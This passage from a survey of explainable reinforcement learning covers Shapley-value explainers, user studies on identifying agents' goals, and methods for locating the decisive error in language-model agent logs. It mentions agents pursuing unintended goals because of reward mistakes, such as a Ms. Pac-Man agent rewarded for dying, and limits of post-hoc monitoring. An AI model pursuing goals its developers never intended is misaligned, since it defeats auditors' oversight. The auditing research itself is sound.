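Here $B$ is the set of features revealed before $i$, and $v(B)$ is the probability of the action when only those features are known. The values always add up to the action's probability with all features known minus its probability with none known, which is 0.5 here, and a feature that never changes the probability gets a value of zero.

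The exact calculation requires $v$ for every set of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so ten features give 1,024 sets and 36 give about 69 billion. Each $v$ is also an average over all the states that match the revealed features, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

Hiding features this way can give credit to a feature the policy doesn't use. The car in the example follows only the arrow, but the distance gets half the credit because it also identifies the junction. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a misprinted distance would change what the car does. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes. They also describe an alternative that fills in hidden features independently of the known ones. It gives an unused feature zero credit, but it can involve running the policy on impossible states, such as a sign that points right and shows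 2 miles.

### Action, outcome and prediction

The framework, called SVERL, calculates separate Shapley values for the agent's action, the return it achieves, and a prediction of that return. To explain the achieved return, it hides features from the agent only in the state being explained. To explain the prediction, it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and hides features only from the predictor.

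In the road-sign example, each turn subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 10. The table shows the values for the direction on the sign, which are the same as those for the distance.

| Junction | Action taken (probability) | Return achieved (points) | Return predicted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the direction affects which way the car turns but not its return, because the left and right routes are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so choosing at random would return 4 points on average instead of 9. The two features share this 5-point difference. The predicted return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, so someone who sees neither feature would predict 8.5. Learning that the car is at the first junction lowers the prediction by half a point, which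 the features again share.

Confusing these values can mislead an auditor. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a small grid where going north is always best. In one state, the agent's vertical position scores −0.5 for the predicted return, although the agent earns 8 points from there whatever it can see. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw if the agent plays well, so no square affects the predicted return, even when the agent must block a winning line. The values for the achieved return, however, correctly highlight the opponent's two marks on that line.

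Shapley values show which inputs matter at a step, but not which steps matter in a run. The parcel robot's position could get a high action score in the open hall, where a wrong turn reduces the return very little. To rank steps, an auditor still needs a score such as StateMask's. SVERL's closest equivalent is the total of the achieved-return values at a step, which is the return lost by acting there without seeing any features. That total is 0 at the first junction and 5 at the second, but it measures how much the whole decision matters, not the influence of any one input.

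Averaging the values over a run doesn't produce a useful summary either, because increases in some states cancel decreases in others. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for any given action, each feature's action values average to zero over the states the policy visits. The same is true of the prediction values.

### How FastSVERL learns the values

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the exponential calculation by training networks to approximate it. Their method, FastSVERL, produces amortised explanations. It explains actions in four steps:

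1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train a network, the characteristic model, to predict the policy's action probabilities with a random set of features hidden. States that differ only in hidden features look identical to the network, so it does best by predicting their average, which is $v$.
3. Train a second network, the Shapley model, to output one number per feature. For any set of features, these numbers should add up to the change in probability from revealing that set.
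4. Add the same amount to every number so that the total is correct.

If $\hat\phi_i(s,a)$ is the Shapley model's number for feature $i$ in state $s$ and action $a$, step 3 minimises the average of

$$\Big|\,v(C)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2$$

over visited states, actions and sets of features $C$. It leaves out the empty and complete sets and chooses very small and very large sets most often.

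At the first junction, revealing either feature alone raises the probability by 0.5, so a perfectly trained network outputs 0.5 for each. These outputs add up to 1 instead of 0.5, so step 4 subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving the correct value of 0.25. Step 4 always corrects the total, so a correct total is no evidence that the network has divided the credit correctly.

Explaining the achieved return requires another model. For every state and every set of hidden features, FastSVERL needs the return of an agent that sees only part of that state and acts normally in all other states. Training a separate model for each combination would be impractical, so a single network takes the state and the set as inputs and learns all the returns together. It can learn from new runs or reuse old ones. Beechey and Şimşek can't prove that this network converges to the correct returns, though it trained reliably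 in their tests.

#### Removing the characteristic model

The characteristic model takes a lot of training, and its errors carry over to the Shapley model. Beechey and Şimşek therefore also try training the Shapley model without it. To estimate $v(C)$, they pick one recorded state that matches the revealed features and use the policy's action probability in that state. These single-sample estimates are noisy but correct on average.

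In a small test, this halved the total training and was as accurate as using exact values of $v$. It saved little for the achieved return, where most of the training goes into the return network.

The method depends on finding matching states. If the parcel robot measures its position to the millimetre, a recorded state may match only itself. Whichever feature is revealed first then seems to determine the action, so all features get equal credit and the explanation is useless. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are a challenge and suggest learning a model of which states to group together.

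Camera images add another problem because a single pixel means little to a person. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends Shapley explanations to Atari agents by first compressing the screen images into 16 numbers. An auditor would still have to find out what each number represents.

### Accuracy and cost

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact values. All the models reached a mean squared error below 0.01. With an error of 0.01, a typical action score would be off by about 0.1, which is a lot for a true score of 0.25. Models that relied on another model's estimates were less accurate than those that used exact values.

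In larger versions, they could measure only how much training it took before the networks stopped improving. The table gives the figures for explaining actions.

| Features | States, at least | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

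In Mastermind, the number of states grew about 6,500-fold with hardly any change in the training needed, though the agents may have visited only a small part of the larger games. In a separate grid test, more states required more training, while more features made little difference. Beechey and Şimşek did not record running times, so a team can't work out a break-even point like those for StateMask.

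Nobody knows how accurate the values are in the larger games, and one published explanation shows why this matters. After guessing AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, the agent guesses CCCB. The Shapley model assigns the most credit to CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and almost none to AACA, which Beechey and Şimşek describe as redundant.

But the first guess is needed to identify the code. The clues from the other three leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. The clue for the first guess, AACA, was one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, which rules out CCBC. The low score may be an approximation error. It may also partly reflect how SVERL hides features. A good player would not have guessed CBCC if the first clue had been different, so the later guesses carry some of the same information as that clue. Either way, an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the low score that the agent could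 do without the first clue.

### Learning from another policy's runs

After an update, a team may have plenty of logs from the old policy but few from the new one. FastSVERL can learn from the old logs by giving each recorded step the weight

$$\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_t(s,a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy to explain and $\pi_t$ is the policy that took the action. In the smallest Mastermind game, these weights reduced the characteristic model's error, but it was still less accurate than with new runs. In a seven-state grid, they made the error worse than no weighting until Beechey and Şimşek rescaled them to add up to 1 in each batch. Capping extreme weights also reduced accuracy.

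This correction is doubtful in theory because the networks need to train on states in proportion to how often the new policy visits them, but the weights compare only action probabilities. Suppose the robot's old policy went straight on or turned right equally often on the landing, and its new policy always goes straight on. The logged right turns get a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 2, so on average the landing counts as much as before, even if the new policy goes there ten times as often. It is therefore unclear why the weights helped in the experiments. Weighting also cannot add states that are missing from the logs.

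### When the policy changes

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation models alongside an agent in the smallest Mastermind game and compared the predicted-return values with the exact ones. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped at about the time the agent's return rose sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low throughout. Keeping explanations current can therefore take much more training than updating the policy. The explanations were also least reliable just after the agent had changed most, when an auditor would most want to consult them.

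The researchers could see the jumps only because they had exact values for comparison. Without those values, the auditor of a parcel robot would see numbers that looked ordinary. Suppose an update makes the robot follow its camera instead of the floor markings whenever the two disagree, but it still goes straight on at the landing. The stored network may still assign most of the credit to the markings. The total will look right, and the auditor may order new floor markings that the robot no longer needs.

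Explanations can also go out of date without any change to the policy. If the car in the road-sign example starts making 90% of its decisions at the first junction, someone who sees neither feature would now expect a right turn with probability 0.9. The direction's true score at that junction drops from 0.25 to 0.05, although the car still turns right. A network trained on the old mix of journeys would still output 0.25.

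Beechey and Şimşek prove that FastSVERL's action and prediction values are exact under ideal training, but only for states the policy visits. They do not measure how quickly a network becomes inaccurate if it stops training while the policy keeps changing, or how well it performs in unfamiliar states. They also leave user studies to future work, so nobody has tested whether people would notice an outdated explanation.

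### Checks a user could run

The simplest safeguard is to store the policy's version number with the explainer and block explanations when that number no longer matches the current policy's. This catches every policy update but not a change in the states the policy encounters.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes two checks, developed for language models and tabular data, that a team could use for unfamiliar states. One is to train the same explainer several times from different random starting points and flag inputs where the results differ. The other is to train a separate network to predict the explainer's error. For flagged inputs, the method calculates a slower estimate by sampling and combines it with the explainer's output. Neither check is likely to detect a policy update, because every network involved has learned from the old policy and they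 may all give the same outdated answer.

The zero-average result suggests another check that takes little computation, though Beechey and colleagues did not propose it. For a right turn, the direction scores 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so the average is zero if the car visits both equally often. If 90% of decisions are at the first junction, the stored scores average 0.2. An average far from zero over recent states is therefore a warning that the explainer is inaccurate or out of date, but an average near zero is little evidence that it is accurate, because errors can cancel out.

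The most direct check is to recalculate some values with the current policy and recent runs. For each feature, the program puts the features in a random order, samples one recorded state that matches the features before it and another that also matches the feature itself, and compares the policy's action probabilities in the two states. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of an action score is at most about 0.03. Checking 50 states with ten features each would take a million queries to the policy, which is manageable for a small network. The auditor should deliberately include the landing, because 50 states drawn at random from thousands of hallway states would probably miss it.

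## Whether explanations let people identify an agent's goal

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. Auditors often need to know what goal an agent is pursuing, because a mistake in the reward can lead it to pursue something its developers never intended, as happened in the network-security simulator. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. Only one kind, a video of past behaviour, let people do clearly better than guessing on every goal.

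### Questions with a right answer

Many studies, like the StateMask survey, ask people what they think of an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such answers measure opinions, not practical use. The answers may also depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, using a task that suits its intended audience. They would still collect opinions, to check whether people's beliefs match their performance. Someone with a firm but mistaken belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

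One objective test is to ask people what the agent will do next, as Lage and colleagues did. Researchers can easily check the answers by running the policy. But Gyevnar and Towers note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so people could study hundreds of explanations and still not see what the actions are for. People may also guess correctly when there are only a few possible actions, and the question is hard to set when there are hundreds. The test also rules out any explanation that includes the next action, even when including it would be useful.

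Goal prediction avoids most of these problems. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, show people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask them to pick its goal from a list. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the rewards. This task is closer to an audit than the Pac-Man agent-selection experiments, where people chose the better of two agents with the same goal. However, it requires training several agents, and the explanation can't include the goal.

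Goal prediction also can't replace next-action prediction. A parcel robot that turns right on the landing and falls because its Q-values are wrong has the same goal as one that goes straight on. An auditor could correctly identify the goal as delivering parcels and still not know that the robot will fall.

### Four agents and four explanations

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One earned a point for each dot it ate, and another earned a point for each power pellet or ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The researchers included this last goal to test whether people could recognise behaviour that looks irrational.

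The explanations differed in both content and medium:

- **Video.** The program finds a recorded state similar to the current one and plays a clip of what the agent did next.
- **Text and chart.** A chart shows the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, and a language model describes the pattern in words.
- **Heat map.** An image highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's next action. The method is called SARFA.
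- **Next action.** A short text describes the action the agent will take.

The chart requires a modified agent. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single Q-value with separate predictions for the next rewards. For the parcel robot in the open hall, a Q-value of 10 would become 20 predicted rewards of −0.1 followed by one of 12.

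The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered four questions per type of explanation, for 1,600 answers in total. Each question showed one screen from the game with one explanation and listed all four goals as possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The same 20 screens appeared with every agent, so the screen alone gave no clue to the goal.

### How often people were right

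The last column shows the overall accuracy that Towers and colleagues report. The other columns come from the answer counts in Towers (2025), *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, which gives a fuller account of the study.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat pellets and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41% | 69% | 58% | 45% | 53.0% |
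| Text and chart | 31% | 32% | 26% | 50% | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 26% | 21% | 27% | 16% | 22.5% |

Even with the video, people chose the wrong goal almost half the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one in 46 answers and identified it correctly in 41. Towers and colleagues think the video works less well when two goals lead to similar behaviour.

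The text and chart helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die. Its rewards were the only negative ones, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. This clue would have disappeared if the researchers had trained the same behaviour with a positive reward for each lost life, and an auditor can't assume that a faulty reward will be negative.

People correctly identified the survival agent's goal 46% of the time with the next-action text, partly because they tended to answer "survive" whichever agent they saw. They gave that answer to 33% of the next-action questions about the other agents.

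The heat map did no better than guessing. Towers and colleagues note that the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, and suggest that the parts of the screen that matter to the network differ from those people consider important. But random guessing would produce this pattern about 32% of the time, so it is weak evidence that people consistently misread the heat map. SARFA heat maps have helped with a different task. In a study Towers describes, chess players solved 72% of puzzles with them and 57% without. Solving a chess puzzle means finding a good move in one position, so knowing which pieces matter at that moment is more useful there than it is for identifying a goal.

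#### Recognising the agent that was trying to die

An auditor should worry most about failing to recognise the self-destructive agent. With the video, people correctly chose "lose a life" for 45% of the questions about this agent and wrongly chose it for 10% of the questions about the others. With the text and chart, the figures were 50% and 8%, so the explanation with the best overall accuracy was not clearly the best for identifying this agent. With the next-action text, they were 26% and 20%. With the heat map, people chose "lose a life" slightly less often when it was right (16%) than when it was wrong (20%).

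Most people who failed to identify the self-destructive agent from the videos thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. An agent heading for a ghost to die looks much like one heading for a ghost to eat it. This agent also avoids edible ghosts, because touching them wouldn't kill it. In a short clip, this avoidance looks like self-preservation.

The agents also played imperfectly. One participant wondered about an agent in a video, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" Similarly, an auditor who sees a parcel robot fall once cannot tell whether it made a mistake or its reward favours falling. She would need to see it approach the stairwell several times.

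#### What the study leaves open

A careful auditor might do better than these participants. The survey took a median of 14 minutes and had no attention checks after the opening questions about each task. Most people spent three to six minutes on the 16 goal questions. Almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on them scored above 35%, though this doesn't prove the extra time helped. The best participant got nine of the 16 right.

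It is also unclear why the video worked. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, and suggest that a description of the next action could serve as that condition. The goal study had such a condition, but none in which people watched the agent continue playing from the screen shown. Any clip shows many actions and their results, so an ordinary clip might have worked as well as one from a similar past state.

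### Confidence, ease and understanding

People rated their confidence in each answer. After each set of four questions, they also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it. In the table, confident answers are those marked "confident" or "very confident", out of 400 for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Of these, correct | Ease | Understanding |
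|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 271 | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart | 180 | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 188 | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Across all four explanation types, people were confident in 859 answers, but only 38% of those were correct. They rated the next-action text almost as highly as the video for understanding, though they did barely better than guessing with it. The text-and-chart explanation came last on both ratings but second in accuracy. The 32 people who said they understood little or nothing from it were right 42% of the time, while the 40 who said they mostly or completely understood it were right 32% of the time. These groups are small, but they provide no evidence that people know when an explanation has helped them.

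Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported answers can't establish whether an explanation works. This is a fair warning, but the ratings were still somewhat informative. The video came first in accuracy and on every rating, and people's confidence was some guide to whether they had identified the goal correctly from a video. They were right 60% of the time when very confident and 31% when unconfident, although four of the only five video answers marked "very unconfident" were also right. Auditors could test themselves on agents with known goals to learn which kinds of explanation leave them overconfident.

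### Finding out why an agent failed

After an incident, an auditor may know the agent's goal but not why it failed to reach it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested an explanation for this situation. A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after an action. They added a reverse world model, which predicts the state that came before. The explanation takes three steps:

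1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The world model predicts the state that would have followed.
3. The reverse world model works backwards from that state and action to an earlier state, and generates an image of it.

The image is meant to show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to choose the right action. The reverse model learns from the agent's training records in reverse order, so it estimates

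$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the earlier state, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state that followed. This is a state that tended to come before the desired one in training, which isn't necessarily a state where the policy would choose the action. An auditor could check by running the policy on the generated state.

#### The coffee experiment

The agents collected ingredients and made coffee in a small grid world. The recipes included oddities such as lava so that people couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers trained the agents in surroundings that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agents fail or work inefficiently.

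All 70 participants watched a video of each of four failures and saw four snapshots from each video. The 37 people in the treatment group, but not the 33 in the control group, also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants then tried to identify the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right one time in 16, or about 6%.

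| Change to the surroundings | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant for every type of change, and both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure. This supported the researchers' hypothesis that the images would help people identify causes. The results also supported their other three hypotheses, that people who saw the images would be more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004), trust the agent more (p ≈ 0.03) and report less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001).

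The accuracy results are strong, but the task may have been easier than a real investigation. The agents had only seen one fixed layout, so a good generated image would closely resemble the original surroundings, and people could find the change by comparing two pictures. An ordinary screenshot from training might have worked as well, but Singh and colleagues did not include a group that saw one. They also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed where the agent first went wrong, which an auditor with a 300-step log would have to find herself.

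The increase in trust is less clearly a good result, because both groups had watched the same agents fail four times and the images did not make another failure less likely. People who understand why a robot fails may reasonably trust it more in surroundings that match its training, but they should trust it less when an object has moved. A general trust questionnaire can't show whether people's trust differs between these situations.

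### Remembered behaviour, single steps and stored scores

In the goal study, only the video used remembered behaviour. The program picks one clip to match the current state, so the video doesn't summarise a whole policy as HIGHLIGHTS does. The text and chart show what the agent predicts will happen after that state, while the next-action text and the heat map explain a single step. The poor results for those last two don't show that every single-step explanation is useless, because the generated images in the coffee experiment were also tied to individual steps and more than doubled people's accuracy. However, people saw those images alongside a video of the run.

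Towers describes a 2023 study by Septon and colleagues that combined summaries of important states with a breakdown of the rewards an agent expected from different sources. Participants were asked which of two goals an agent put first, or whether it favoured neither. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), most participants said that a condensed explanation of a whole run made an agent's goals easier to understand than explanations of each step. This is weaker evidence, because it records participants' opinions and doesn't test whether they could identify the goals.

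None of these studies compared stored step scores, such as those from a mask network, with summaries or remembered behaviour. Scores alone would probably do badly at identifying an agent's goal because they measure how much a step matters but not which outcome the agent is pursuing. When a ghost comes close, the next move matters a great deal both to an agent trying to survive and to one trying to die, so both moves could score 0.9.

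Scores could still help if they were used to choose what people watch. A fair test would show people clips of the same length, selected by a mask network, by similarity to the current state or at random, and ask the same question about the agent's goal. In the goal study, which came close to this test, the researchers chose the 20 screens partly by the gap between the best and worst Q-values and partly for variety. All four types of explanation used the same screens, so the results can't show whether choosing them by importance made a difference.

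## Finding the decisive step in the logs of language-model agents

When an agent built on a language model fails, an auditor has to search a long log for the step where it first went wrong. Such an agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool, such as a web search, then a program runs the tool and the model reads the result. The log records all this text. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the log of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

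One example is a bank that uses an agent to approve loans. At step 5 the agent reads that an applicant earns 36,000 a year, but at step 8 it records this as her monthly income. Every later calculation is correct given that figure, and at step 58 the agent approves a loan she can't repay. An auditor can have a language model read this log and identify the step that went wrong, but must then pay for a new reading of every other log. Alternatively, a team can train a scorer once and reuse it.

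### What counts as the decisive step

Failure attribution means finding the earliest step whose error caused a run to fail. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, define it through an imagined rerun. Replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the agent continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error. The target is the earliest:

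$$t^*=\min\{t : t \text{ is a decisive error}\}$$

Rejecting the loan at step 58 would also have produced the right result, so steps 8 and 58 are both decisive, and the answer is step 8.

The definition is harder to apply when a run contains several errors. Suppose the loan agent also opened the wrong file at step 3 and corrected this at step 4. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the definition that assumes the rest of the run goes correctly after the replacement. Taken literally, this makes the harmless error at step 3 decisive, because a correct run from there would have succeeded. Annotators therefore have to ignore errors that the agent corrected.

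Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. Fifty of these were critical. Of the rest, the agents later repaired 205, 22 had no effect, and 104 persisted to the end. Each run therefore had on average about two lasting errors besides the critical one that the benchmark counts, and an auditor may need to fix those too.

If the loan agent had misread both the income and the interest rate, correcting only one might not have fixed the result. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore define the general target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result, although they test their method on single steps. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead label every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure. They point out that annotators usually can't rerun an agent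 from a corrected step and have to guess what would have happened.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most of these methods use a 2025 benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require web browsing, coding or reading files. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step.

| Part of the benchmark | Runs | Average steps | Longest run |
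|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | 126 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Hand-crafted | 58 | 51.6 | 130 |

The names describe how the teams of agents came about. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the first kind, and people designed the second, Magentic-One.

These agents run on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that their developers gave instructions and tools but did not train on the benchmark's tasks. The agents have no Q-values for these tasks, so an auditor can't calculate action gaps. Mask networks are also hard to apply because they rely on replacing actions with random ones, and a random string of text is almost always nonsense.

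### Asking a language model to read the log

FALAT uses a language model to narrow the search in several stages:

1. It writes down how the task should have gone, using the task description, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It ignores the intermediate steps, because they can agree with one another and still rest on the same mistake.
2. It summarises the log at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
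3. It labels how these steps affect one another. One may introduce an error, for example, while another builds on it or corrects it. It discards steps whose effects never reach the final answer.
4. It keeps up to three candidates, judges whether correcting each would have led to the right answer, and chooses the earliest that passes.
5. It compares this step with the two steps on either side of it and may switch to one of them.

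In the loan example, the third stage should link the approval at step 58 back to the income figure at step 8. But the language model only predicts what a correction would have changed, and FALAT doesn't rerun the agent to check.

The table shows how often FALAT found the decisive step with three models. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it was within five steps of the annotated step.

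| Language model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Hand-crafted, within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 42.0% | 22.2% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 53.4% |

FALAT's best results, 46.0% and 29.1%, come from different models. CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes from the log, reached at most 37.3% and 17.0% with the same three models. FALAT's 29.1% is based on only 58 hand-crafted runs, so its standard error is about six percentage points.

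Counting nearby steps as correct makes the method more useful to an auditor who will read part of the log anyway. A window of five steps either side of the chosen step contains 11 steps, and the median hand-crafted run has 32. That window would contain the decisive step about half the time, compared with at most about a third for a randomly placed window of the same size. The auditor would still have to recognise the error when she reached it.

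Rafi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model alone is not enough. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best single-prompt result in their comparison, at 38.8% and 18.9%. But when Qi and colleagues tried newer models with a single prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 46.8% and 27.6%, almost the same as FALAT's best results. FALAT might also improve with a newer model, but neither paper tested that.

The critical step remains difficult to find in long logs. Qi and colleagues added 86 failed runs, averaging about 120 steps each, from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The best single-prompt models found the critical step in 17.4% of these runs. Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, which traces whether each error was repaired and whether it affected the outcome, found it in 24.4%.

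Each log also has to be analysed separately. Yeh and colleagues found that GPT-5 took about 40 seconds to answer a single prompt about one log. That is manageable for an auditor explaining one bad loan, but 10,000 failed runs would take about 110 hours of processing, and methods with several stages need several calls per log.

### A scorer that learns from successful runs

Yeh and colleagues propose a scorer called OAT, which learns only from successful runs. These are easy to collect and need no step labels. An open language model first reads each run, and the program averages the model's internal activations over each step and compresses them to 64 numbers. A small network then learns to reconstruct how these numbers change over a successful run. For a failed run, the score of step $t$ is the squared distance between its actual numbers $h_t$ and the reconstruction $\hat h_t$:

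$$e_t=\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2$$

The program flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. It sets the threshold so that 80% of steps in held-out successful runs fall below it.

A high score means that a step is unusual, but an unusual step can be correct. If the loan agent calls an employer because a payslip looks forged, that step may score high only because few successful runs include it.

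Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks, and trained OAT on 80% of them. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect method. On failed runs from the same tasks, OAT scored 0.435, GPT-4o 0.212 and GPT-5 0.181. Choosing one step at random scored 0.255, higher than both prompted GPT models, so OAT's lead of more than 20 points over them mostly reflects how badly they did. A standard anomaly detector that looked at each step separately scored 0.411, so modelling the flow of a run added little.

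On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive one in 45% of runs. GPT-5, which could also name several steps, named it in 27.5%. However, three steps picked at random from a ten-step run would include it 30% of the time.

The paper also describes OAT as 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting. That figure excludes the time to extract the activations, on the grounds that the agent's own model computes them anyway. If the agent runs on a closed model such as GPT-4o, a second model has to read the log to produce them. Extraction takes about a second on two powerful processors, and with that time included, OAT is 4 to 35 times faster than prompting.

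OAT can't warn a monitor during a run because it needs the complete log. It rescales every run to the same length and fits a smooth curve through all its steps. Yeh and colleagues nevertheless say OAT's speed makes real-time attribution practical.

### A scorer that learns from unlabelled failures

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues argue in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) that successful runs contain no information about how agents fail. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP can learn what ordinary steps look like and search for exceptions.

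SOAP also starts from a language model's internal activations. It finds the main directions in which these vary across all the steps and selects a band of directions. If $q_t$ is how strongly step $t$ lies along that band, on average, its first score is

$$S_t=\frac{1}{q_t+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Steps that fit the usual pattern poorly score high.

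Later steps can look worse than the original mistake, because an agent that works from a wrong figure may produce error messages and failed retries. SOAP therefore passes some of their scores back to the earlier steps they depend on:

$$\widetilde S_i=S_i+\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}}$$

The weight $w_{i,t}$ measures how strongly the model draws on step $i$ when it processes step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the later scores to pass back. In the loan example, any high scores on the affordability calculations would raise the score of step 8, where the income figure came from.

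Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested each method on half of the Who&When runs, using the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The ErrorProbe method prompts one model to analyse the log and another to check the analysis.

| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| ErrorProbe | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP, first score only | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| SOAP, complete | 47.6% | 34.5% |

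Passing scores back helped much more on short runs than on long ones, although long runs leave more room for a mistake to spread.

SOAP still uses some step labels. The researchers set aside 20% of the runs, with the decisive steps marked, to choose the band of directions and other settings. On the algorithm-generated runs, using every direction instead of the selected band lowered the accuracy of the first score from 39.2% to 12.2%. A team without any labelled failures would have to use settings chosen on another system, without knowing whether they would still work.

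Some evidence suggests that a scorer can transfer between benchmarks. A version of SOAP built from the hand-crafted Who&When runs found the decisive step in 21.0% of runs in another benchmark, compared with 23.2% for a version built from that benchmark's own runs. But both sets of runs came from Magentic-One, so this comparison doesn't test how well SOAP would work on a redesigned agent.

Other scorers learn directly from labelled failures. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. They report that it beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison by 5.65 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs and 9.19 on the hand-crafted ones. Labelling that many failures takes a lot of work, and a team that changes its agent may have to repeat some of it.

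### Progress advantage

A scorer may not need its own training. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, as part of post-training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to score each step by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning.

#### Where the formula comes from

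Post-training usually rewards good results but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. If $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t-\beta\,d_t\big)\Big],\qquad d_t=\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is all the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $r_t$ is the reward for it. The term $d_t$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference on that token, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by an amount that grows with the token's value:

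$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\;e^{\,(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

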